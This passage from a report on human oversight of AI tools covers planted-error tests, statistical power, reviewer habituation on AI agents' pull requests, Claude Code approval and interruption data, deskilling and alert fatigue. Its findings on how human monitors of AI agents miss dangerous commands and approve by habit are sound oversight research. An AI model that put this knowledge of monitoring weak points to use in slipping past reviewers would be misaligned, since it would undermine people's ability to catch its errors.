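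Only 143 testers blocked the command, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

- Margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053) = 0.021
- Interval = 13.6% ± 2.1 points, or about 11.5% to 15.7%

Chance therefore can't explain the low figure. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a similar decline in airport security, where a study of threat projection data found that officers' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

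The decline among the software testers is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one planted prompt, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or how the vendor timed the swap. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to see the dangerous command late, the late group would have contained more hasty people from the start.

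The test conditions could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Developers with their own work at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The dangerous commands were also obvious, and people would probably catch fewer subtle ones.

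Each tester saw only one planted prompt, so the test can't show whether a person who missed it was usually careless or would have learned from the mistake. Anthropic also gives no figure for how often the same testers blocked safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. The company published the result to support its move from manual approval to automated checks, which gave it an interest in a low catch rate. The test is still strong evidence that asking people for approval does not ensure they read what they approve, but it is a poor guide to the exact catch rate in any particular workplace.

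According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review agent actions flagged by AI companies' automated monitors.

### Planting errors at the claims office

The best source of realistic errors is the tool's own record. The office can take closed claims where the audit found the tool was wrong, change the names and dates, and put them back in the queue with the original recommendation and reasons. It can do this only because it saved the panel exactly as handlers saw it. An invented error would need invented reasons, which might look odd to an experienced handler.

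Using complete old claims, instead of changing the recommendation on a live one, also lets a senior handler at the office check each file beforehand. The handler can remove unrealistic claims and confirm that each file contains the evidence against the recommendation. Some airport systems similarly show recorded images of whole bags instead of projecting an item onto a passenger's bag, and Buser and colleagues note that staff can then inspect each image beforehand and remove unrealistic ones.

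The experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is a model for this check. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one of the user's stated requirements, and the evidence that exposed the error was always displayed. The reviewers were AI models, so the results are weak evidence about people, but the design would work equally well with handlers.

The errors should vary in difficulty, because a miss on an easy one means something different from a miss on a hard one:

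| Difficulty | Planted error | What the handler must do to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The tool recommends "pay", but the policy expired before the accident | Read the first page of the file |
| Medium | The tool recommends "refer" because of a missing receipt, but the receipt is in the file | Open the attachments |
| Hard | The tool recommends "pay", but the repair bill lists parts for a different model of car | Compare two documents |

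Handlers who miss the easy errors are probably not looking at the file, while those who miss only the hard ones may be checking too briefly to notice a conflict between documents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they reviewed the steps an AI agent had taken. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The office therefore can't rely on handlers' own sense of how well they check.

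A planted error must not be able to cause harm. Before the first test, the office should make sure its software cannot send a payment or a letter for a planted claim, even if a handler approves it and a colleague picks up the file. Planted claims also take time away from real customers, but 80 a month at 4 minutes each would take the whole office only about five hours.

The office should start with two planted errors per handler per month, at random times, including the end of the day. If a handler decides 1,000 claims a month, about 150 of the recommendations are already wrong, so two more raise the error rate only from 15% to 15.2%.

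To test the panel of reasons, the office can give each planted error to two handlers and randomly choose which one sees the panel. A lower catch rate with the panel would suggest that the reasons persuade handlers to accept errors, while a higher rate would suggest that they make checking easier. Six months would give 240 trials with the panel and 240 without it, enough to detect a difference of about 13 percentage points. Panels that handlers saw on earlier cases would still affect their checking in both groups.

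Afterwards, the office should tell handlers which claims were planted and show them the evidence they missed. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, which makes sense if the aim is to improve detection. If the aim is to measure attention, the office should wait until the end of the month, because a handler who has just learned of a miss will probably check the next few claims more carefully than usual.

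### How many planted errors are enough

Planting two errors a month for each of 40 handlers gives 80 trials a month. Suppose the handlers caught 48 of the 80 in month 1 (60%) and 24 in month 6 (30%). The fall of 30 points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true fall is probably between 15 and 45 points. The office can be confident that handlers are catching fewer errors if it used the same mix of easy and hard errors in both months.

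For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted errors in each period is:

- Planted errors per period = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates before and after the change. The formula treats every trial as independent, which is only approximately true when each handler contributes two:

| Fall in the catch rate | Planted errors needed in each period | Time at 80 a month |
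|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 30% | 40 | Two weeks |
| From 60% to 40% | 95 | Five weeks |
| From 60% to 50% | 385 | Five months |

The same data are useless for judging one person, because each handler gets only two planted errors a month. A handler who catches 60% of planted errors in the long run has a 16% chance of missing both in a given month. If all 40 handlers caught errors at that rate, about six would miss both each month. A handler who catches only 30% still has a 9% chance of catching both.

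After a year and 24 planted errors, the margin of error around one handler's catch rate would still be about 20 percentage points. Buser and colleagues found that comparing airport officers with even modest reliability took about 100 projections per officer, as long as the images were hard enough. They recommend a higher standard for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, and meeting it took 214 projections on average. A claims handler who received two planted errors a month would need almost nine years to reach 214.

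### Objections

Planting errors means deceiving staff, at least for a few minutes. The office can limit this by announcing the programme in advance and keeping secret only which claims are planted. Airport officers know about threat projection, and Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted images because they thought deceiving professional radiologists would be impossible in practice. An announcement may make handlers more careful, so the office should announce the programme before it measures the first catch rate. If the programme is permanent, the office needs to measure how well handlers check when they know about it.

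Regulators have accepted planted errors in principle. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends regular "anomaly injections" in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), with a record of how accurately and quickly people respond. The checklist limits these injections to situations where they would not harm individuals or the operators' performance. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking that human review is meaningful.

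Handlers may resent the tests, particularly if they expect punishment for a miss. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores. Even so, Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said threat projection made their work more engaging. The office should report only group results, both because this is kinder to handlers and because two planted errors a month are too few to judge an individual. If the catch rate falls, the office should look first at workload, the panel and the files.

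A small organisation could fairly object to the cost of these tests. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare testing whether people detect wrong outputs with using a checklist, which is cheaper. A checklist can confirm that staff received training and have a stop button, but not that they notice mistakes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with tests where the checklist leaves doubt.

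When a tool is very accurate, planted errors can change the behavior they are meant to measure. If the tool were wrong on one claim in 1,000, two planted errors a month would triple the number of errors a handler encountered. Handlers might then check more carefully and trust the tool less than it deserved. The office could instead plant one error per handler per quarter, which would give 40 trials a quarter, just enough to detect a fall from 60% to 30%.

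Handlers may also learn to recognise the test, as airport officers do when a projected gun cuts through the heel of a shoe. The office can stop using planted claims that nearly everyone catches, and ask handlers during the debriefing whether anything gave the planted claims away. The random audit is a stronger check, as covert tests are for airports. If handlers catch more of the planted errors but still follow 70% of the tool's own wrong recommendations, they have probably learned to spot the test.

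## When experienced users check less

Handlers at the claims office followed 74.0% of the tool's recommendations in month 1 and 88.7% in month 6. Many organisations would have only those two figures, because they don't run audits or plant errors. A rise like this might mean that users have learned when the tool is right, that the tool has improved, or that the cases have become easier. It might also mean that users are too busy to check properly or now approve out of habit. The tool's owner can welcome better-informed users or a better tool, but needs to address overwork and habit.

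### Five explanations and their signs

| Why approval rises | Sign in favour | Sign against |
|---|---|---|
| Users have learned which recommendations to trust | They follow more right recommendations but no more wrong ones | They catch fewer planted errors |
| The system has improved | A random audit finds fewer wrong recommendations | The audit finds as many as before |
| The cases have become easier | The rise disappears when the analyst compares cases of the same kind | The rise is just as large on difficult cases |
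| Users have too much work | Approvals rise on busy days and fall again on quiet ones | The rise is just as large on quiet days |
| Users approve out of habit | They catch fewer planted errors as they gain experience, even on quiet days | Their catch rate holds steady |

A calculation can show whether a more accurate tool is enough to explain a rise in agreement. In month 1, handlers followed 80% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. If they had kept to those rates while the tool's accuracy improved from 85% to 95%, agreement would have risen only from 74% to 78%. Even a perfect tool would have raised it only to 80%. A rise to 88.7% therefore means that the handlers' behaviour changed, regardless of any change in the tool's accuracy.

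Experienced users can check less both because the tool has improved and because approving has become a habit. Improvement leaves them fewer errors to find, which may encourage them to approve without looking, so evidence that the tool got better doesn't rule out habit.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a public record of how reviewers behave. A programmer proposes a change to a project by submitting a pull request, which someone else can review before the change becomes part of the code. AI coding agents now submit pull requests too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from these agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

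The researchers split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. The researchers also pooled all the reviews and divided them into ten equal groups by the reviewer's experience. Approval was 27.9% in the least experienced group and 42.4% in the most experienced.

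Most of the difference between 6.7 and 14.5 points comes from how the two figures are calculated. The 14.5 points are the gap between the two ends of a trend, while the 6.7 points are the gap between the averages of its first and second halves. The average is 29.3% for the first five experience groups and 36.7% for the last five, a gap of 7.4 points, which is close to 6.7.

The pooled groups may also contain different people. If the researchers sorted reviews by each person's running count, the first group would contain roughly the first three reviews by each person. The last group would come almost entirely from the most active reviewers, since only 52 of the 400 wrote 50 or more reviews. If those reviewers were lenient from the start, approval would rise across the groups even if nobody changed. The split halves avoid this problem because every reviewer appears in both. Giving each reviewer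 equal weight makes the rise 6.1 points, so 6 to 7 points is the safer estimate.

Reviewers also left fewer comments on particular lines of code. These inline comments fell by 22% between the first and last experience groups, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose the most tended to cut their comments the most. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of habit, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely.

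The argument that fewer comments and more approvals show less checking is weaker than it looks, because a comment usually records a problem the reviewer found. Better code would produce the same pattern, even if reviewers still read every line. The two measures also overlap, since a GitHub reviewer can comment without approving, which lowers the approval rate.

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The paper infers that pull requests waited longer in the queue and that reviewers spent less time inspecting code, but it didn't measure active review time. A longer wait suggests a heavier workload. But reviews that took longer were not clearly more likely to end in approval, so the study gives little direct evidence that workload caused the rise.

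### What the study's controls rule out

Approvals might have risen over the year regardless of experience. To test this, Yu and colleagues estimated how approval varied with experience and with the date for each of 343 reviewers. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for 46%, which suggests that experience mattered more. But a reviewer's experience always grows as time passes, and the median reviewer in the study wrote only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

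Later pull requests were no smaller than earlier ones, which is some evidence that the work did not become easier. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a 50-line change can be trivial or risky.

The comparison with human-written code is more informative. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human-written code 37.8% of the time. Approval of agents' code rose to 41.7% by July, while approval of human-written code fell to 29.1% by June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But an improvement in the agents' code would also produce this pattern, and all four agents in the comparison were updated during 2025.

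Among people who reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This rules out improvement in a single agent as the explanation, but not improvement in all three. The comparison was also small, with only 75 combinations of reviewer and agent.

The study did not measure code quality, as its authors acknowledge, so it cannot show whether users checked less out of habit or as a sensible response to better code. Counting the defects in approved code would not be enough to tell. Suppose 30 of every 100 AI-written changes had defects at first, and reviewers caught 60% of those. A year later, only 10 of every 100 had defects, but reviewers caught 20%. If reviewers approved every sound change, the share of approved changes with defects would fall from about 15% to 8%, even though reviewers had become much worse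 at finding defects.

To find out what share of defects reviewers caught, researchers would need to have experts check a random sample of all submitted changes, including rejected ones. The experts should not know the date of a change or the original reviewer's verdict.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after around 750 sessions. The study also measured how often users interrupted a turn, which is the work the agent does between starting on an instruction and stopping. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

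Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. If so, approving fewer actions by hand need not weaken supervision. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three ways to oversee an agent: setting its task and limits in advance, monitoring it as it works, and auditing the results. A log of approvals records little of this. Someone who restricts the agent to one folder and tests its output may have more control than someone who clicks through a hundred approval prompts.

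The figures are also consistent with users checking less carefully. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user on automatic approval has to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. In Anthropic's analysis, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone.

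Counting interruptions per turn can also hide a fall in scrutiny if turns get longer. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users who interrupted 5% of turns would interrupt once per 100 actions, while experienced users who interrupted 9% of turns would interrupt only 0.75 times per 100 actions. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because expertise at a task differs from experience with the tool.

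The comparison also involves different people. The study came out in February 2026, and its data on experience cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from others from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Manual approval is also the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting they prefer.

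The rate of interruptions nearly doubled, but The Decoder describes the rise as slight, and at 4 percentage points it is small compared with the 20-point rise in automatic approval. The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

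These figures show that experienced users supervise differently, but not that they catch as many mistakes. To find out whether they do, an owner would need experts to judge whether the agent went wrong in a random sample of sessions. The owner could then compare how often users interrupted faulty work with how often they interrupted sound work, as the claims office does with wrong and right recommendations.

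### Permission prompts and plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish this, because most commands are probably safe. If 10 of 1,000 commands were dangerous, a user could approve 97% overall whether they refused all ten or only one. The test with planted commands, in which testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, is much better evidence of inattention.

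The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that still appear. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. If these rules mostly removed prompts for safe commands, the remaining prompts would be for riskier commands on average, and careful users would reject a larger share of them. From mid-August, an automated check replaced most prompts by default for many customers, so later approval rates will come from a different mix of people and commands.

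The high rejection rate for plans doesn't necessarily show that explanations make people more careful, although a plan does explain more than a prompt. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in words the user can compare with the original request, while a prompt may show only a line of code whose effects are hard to predict.

But reviewing a plan is also a different task from answering a permission prompt. The user decides whether the plan is what they want, which they are well placed to judge, rather than whether a command is safe to run. In Anthropic's study of expertise, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task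 (65%), well ahead of an imminent risky or destructive command (34%).

Users may reject a plan to add a requirement or choose a different approach, even if they found no mistake. Prompts also appear dozens or hundreds of times a day, so users have far more opportunity to get used to them. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore combines the effects of explanation, subject, frequency and how often there is something to reject.

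An experiment could isolate the effect of an explanation by asking users the same question with and without one. A random half of the permission prompts would include a sentence on what the command will change, and both halves would include a few harmless imitations of dangerous commands. A similar test could plant a step that contradicts the user's request in a plan, then show that plan with and without reasons. If people caught more planted errors with the explanation and didn't reject many more sound actions, the explanation would be the cause of the improvement.

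### What developers say about fatigue and habit

Developers' own accounts suggest that they check less partly because of habit, tedium and workload. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third described having three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything". A log of approvals might look the same in all three cases.

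Salerno and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. If Anthropic calculated that figure the same way as the later 97%, the share that users rejected fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have started approving prompts out of habit, but the commands may also have improved.

Other survey answers support the idea that people learn where to direct their attention. 76.6% said they check requests more carefully when they involve writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. About 32% said they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably. Checking familiar, low-risk requests less can be sensible if the user still notices the exceptions.

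People may misjudge whether they notice them. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. The software testers who missed most of the planted commands were different people in an artificial setting, so their results do not directly contradict the survey. But the two results together are a reason to test users' claims about how careful they are before accepting them.

Explanations can add to users' workload. Salerno and colleagues found that 42.1% of respondents sometimes skip an agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. If an owner finds that a written rationale helped in the first week, they should check later whether people still read it.

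The survey by Wu and colleagues shows that people who are careful in one part of a job may not be careful in another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among other developers, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An action can matter even if it leaves no trace in the code, for example when an agent reads a file of passwords. The claims office could find that handlers check repair bills closely but accept a warning about a missing receipt without reading it.

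Developers who knew about the risks were also more likely to approve actions without close review. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness made people less careful, but it suggests that another warning about risk may not be enough to make them check more closely.

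In Wu and colleagues' study, 83% of developers said that agents had lightened their workload, but 63% rated at least half of the ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. A manager who counts only hours or completed tasks could miss this kind of fatigue.

Both studies rely on volunteers' reports of their own behaviour, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general. Neither followed the same people over time. The studies are better evidence of why people approve without checking than of how much checking declines.

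### Loss of skill

Users who have stopped checking can start again only if they still know how. Decision records can't show whether they do, because users make every decision with the tool's recommendation on the screen. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* warns that, for this reason, measures of trust and reliance may miss a loss of independent judgement.

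The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

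Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They found no significant change in the average number of adenomas per examination. The number of advanced adenomas was almost identical, so the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of these most dangerous growths.

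The study also compared the same doctors in autumn and winter, with no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI, so it could not measure the skilling effect. The patients seen after the AI arrived were slightly younger and more often male. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling, and lists changes in patients, season and existing trends as possible explanations for this study's result.

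A heavier workload could also explain why the doctors found fewer adenomas. The analysis includes 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived and 1,382, with and without AI, from the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 at each centre after the AI's arrival, so the real increase may have been larger. If these counts reflect how busy the doctors were, the doctors may have had less time or been more tired.

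The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, so one unusual centre is less likely to have caused it. They also said the decline was stronger in centres that began with higher detection rates. Chance alone can produce that pattern, because a centre with an unusually good first period tends to fall back towards its normal rate in the next.

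Critics also question whether a decline would necessarily be harmful. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance both with and without AI.

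In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, three of the study's authors called their work hypothesis-generating. They also said that deskilling could make AI look better in randomised trials than it is, just as withdrawing the claims panel for a week would overstate its benefit.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

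| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times as high afterwards (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely in this group.

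The Polish trial measured doctors who still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian trial measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of ability. Scientific American reports that the Polish researchers think continuous exposure to AI can make doctors less motivated and less focused. However, the Norwegian trial had no group that never used AI either, and its inexperienced doctors gained many months of practice between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

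New staff face a different risk, that of never learning a skill the tool makes unnecessary. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Such students might later read faulty code carefully and still approve it because they can't follow it.

The claims office can test for loss of skill using the first judgments handlers make before they see the recommendation. These were right 69% of the time in both months, so handlers seem to judge claims as well as before. With about 500 first judgments a month, the difference between months has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a small loss could go unnoticed. The office should also report new recruits separately, since a stable average could hide their slower progress.

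### A checklist for a rising approval rate

A system's owner can start with the questions that existing logs can answer before moving to those that need an audit or a test. At the claims office, the answers rule out a better tool and easier claims as reasons for less checking, and a large loss of skill is unlikely. Handlers are missing more errors, and the office still has to find out how much of this comes from workload and how much from habit.

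| Question | How to answer it | Claims office, month 1 to month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the log still cover the same decisions? | List changes to default settings, standing rules and batch approval | Yes, handlers still decide every claim |
| Are these the same people? | Compare each user's early and late decisions, and count who left | Yes, the same 40 handlers |
| Have the cases become easier? | Compare approval rates within each kind of case | No, 200 of 1,000 claims were difficult in both months |
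| Has the system improved? | Audit a random sample that includes rejected recommendations | No, it was right on 850 of 1,000 claims in both months |
| Do users follow more wrong recommendations? | Calculate the over-reliance rate | Yes, up from 40% to 70% |
| Do users catch fewer planted errors? | Use the same mix of easy and hard errors each time | Yes, down from 60% to 30% |
| Can users still judge cases unaided? | Collect first judgments on a random sample | Apparently, with 69% right in both months |
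| Have users moved their checking elsewhere? | Look at time spent on difficult cases, interruptions and later corrections | Not yet known, because average review time can't show it |
| Do users check better when they have time? | Compare planted errors on busy and quiet days | Not yet known; three months of tests would give a margin of error of about 12 points |

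## When experienced users reject or ignore good advice

In month 6, handlers at the claims office overrode the tool on 113 of the 1,000 audited claims. The tool was wrong on 45 of these, but on the other 68 the handlers rejected good advice. An owner who saw only the 11.3% override rate could not tell how many overrides were mistakes, or whether the handlers had read the advice.

### Three meanings of an override

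A correct override, a rejection of good advice and a decision by someone who never read the advice can leave the same entry in a decision log. The owner needs reading times and audited cases to tell them apart:

| Type | What the log shows | What the audit shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct override | The user had time to read the advice and often recorded a reason | The advice was wrong |
| Good advice rejected | The same | The advice was right |
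| Advice never read | The user never opened the advice, or closed it too quickly to read it | The advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong |

The analyst should first exclude cases where the user didn't read the advice, because a user who ignores every recommendation will still depart from some wrong ones by luck. Reading 20 words takes about five seconds, so a user who closes a 20-word pop-up within one second can't have read it. At the claims office, the recommendation is always on the screen, so there is no closing time to measure. The office could occasionally ask handlers, just after a decision, what the tool had recommended.

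Comparing handlers' first judgments with the tool's recommendations also gives an upper limit on how often handlers ignore the tool. The two differed on 380 of 1,000 claims, so handlers who never looked at the tool would override it 38% of the time. In month 6, handlers overrode it on 113 of those 380 claims. Even if they read none of those 113 recommendations, they ignored the tool on only about 30% of claims (113 of 380), assuming they ignored it equally often on every kind of claim.

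The audit can then show where overrides help. Suppose the 113 overrides divide like this:

| Kind of claim | Correct overrides | Good advice rejected | Share of overrides that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (800) | 15 | 48 | 24% |
| Difficult (200) | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| All | 45 | 68 | 40% |

Handlers were usually wrong to override the tool on routine claims and usually right on difficult ones. Telling them to override less on all claims would prevent mistakes on routine claims but cause them on difficult ones.

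*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found a similar division at a real car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. They did so 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%, according to the research review in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). But overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little sales history to learn from.

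The same review describes warehouse workers at Alibaba who packed some orders in smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended, because the algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress. Other workers chose larger boxes, possibly to save effort. An owner who counted both simply as overrides would not have distinguished a flaw in the algorithm from a possible shortcut by staff.

### When most alerts are false

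Some tools stay silent on most cases and raise an alert only when they detect a problem. If the problem is rare, even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the claims office adds a detector for forged documents, which appear in 1% of claims. The detector catches 90% of forgeries (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 95% of honest claims (its specificity). Among 10,000 claims:

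- 100 contain a forgery, and the detector raises an alert on 90 of them.
- 9,900 are honest, and the detector raises an alert on 5% of them, or 495.
- The share of alerts that are true is 90 ÷ (90 + 495), or about 15%.

The detector is right on almost 95% of all claims, but a handler who sees only the alerts will find that about 85% are wrong. The result depends much more on specificity and on how common forgery is than on sensitivity:

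| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% of claims contain a forgery | 900 | 450 | 67% |

The number of alerts that help handlers may be even smaller than these figures suggest. If handlers would have caught 80 of the 90 forgeries without help, they have to deal with 585 alerts to catch 10 more.

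Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have seen too many, especially false ones. A high dismissal rate does not prove fatigue, because 85% of these alerts are false and a perfect handler would dismiss them after checking. A handler who dismissed every alert unread would have a rate only 15 points higher, but would miss all 90 forgeries that the detector found. The office should therefore track the share of true alerts that handlers act on, and whether it falls as alerts accumulate.

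Radiologists have described a similar burden. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read brain scans remotely with a tool that detects bleeding. Only 18.5% agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% thought the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. About 31% said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions.

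Half of the surveyed radiologists (50.8%) trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only 3.1% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. As a second reader, the tool can catch a radiologist's mistakes only by disagreeing, so this distrust could waste much of its value. But doubting a conflicting alert is sensible if most alerts are false, as long as the radiologist looks at the scan again. The survey did not measure whether radiologists looked again.

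### What critical-care clinicians want from an explanation

An explanation could help people sort true alerts from false ones quickly. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The clinicians wanted short, optional explanations that pointed to something they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate. They found a patient's length of stay less useful because they already knew that long stays carry risks.

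The interviewers also showed participants alerts that a patient was likely to deteriorate, with conflicting explanations from two methods. In one case, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. Most participants did not mind the conflict as long as the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. One nurse said of such an alert, "I would probably always take that seriously". However, three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

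Every alert in these scenarios was correct, so the study can't show whether a conflicting explanation would help clinicians spot a false alarm or lead them to dismiss a true one. Participants also said that too many false alerts would destroy their trust, however good the explanations were.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most to junior staff and new users, and less once people have seen a tool perform well. None of the participants had used an AI-based alert system at work, so the claim about experienced users is a prediction. If it is right, users who open explanations less often are not necessarily ignoring the alerts. The system's owner should log explanation views and responses to alerts separately.

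### Aversion after seeing an algorithm err

People may also reject good advice because they remember the tool's mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed people an algorithm's forecasts, then let them choose whether to rely on the algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. It fits the finding that failures usually affect trust more than successes do.

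Later research showed that aversion to algorithms is neither universal nor fixed. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) reduced it by letting people make small changes to the algorithm's output. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites other work in which aversion was stronger for uncertain or subjective tasks, and several experiments in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. One of these experiments is by Logg and colleagues, whom Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite for the finding that people, especially experts, favour their own judgment over an algorithm's. Both findings can be true, because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still prefer their own opinion to both.

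Users can keep rejecting good advice even if they have no bias against algorithms. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a mathematical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person learns whether a recommendation was right only if they choose to act. For example, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never find out that the machine was right to recommend one. A perfectly rational person in this position can fail to learn how good the machine is and overrule it indefinitely. Claims handlers face the same problem when they pay a claim that the tool recommended referring.

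### Seven clearance sales at Zara

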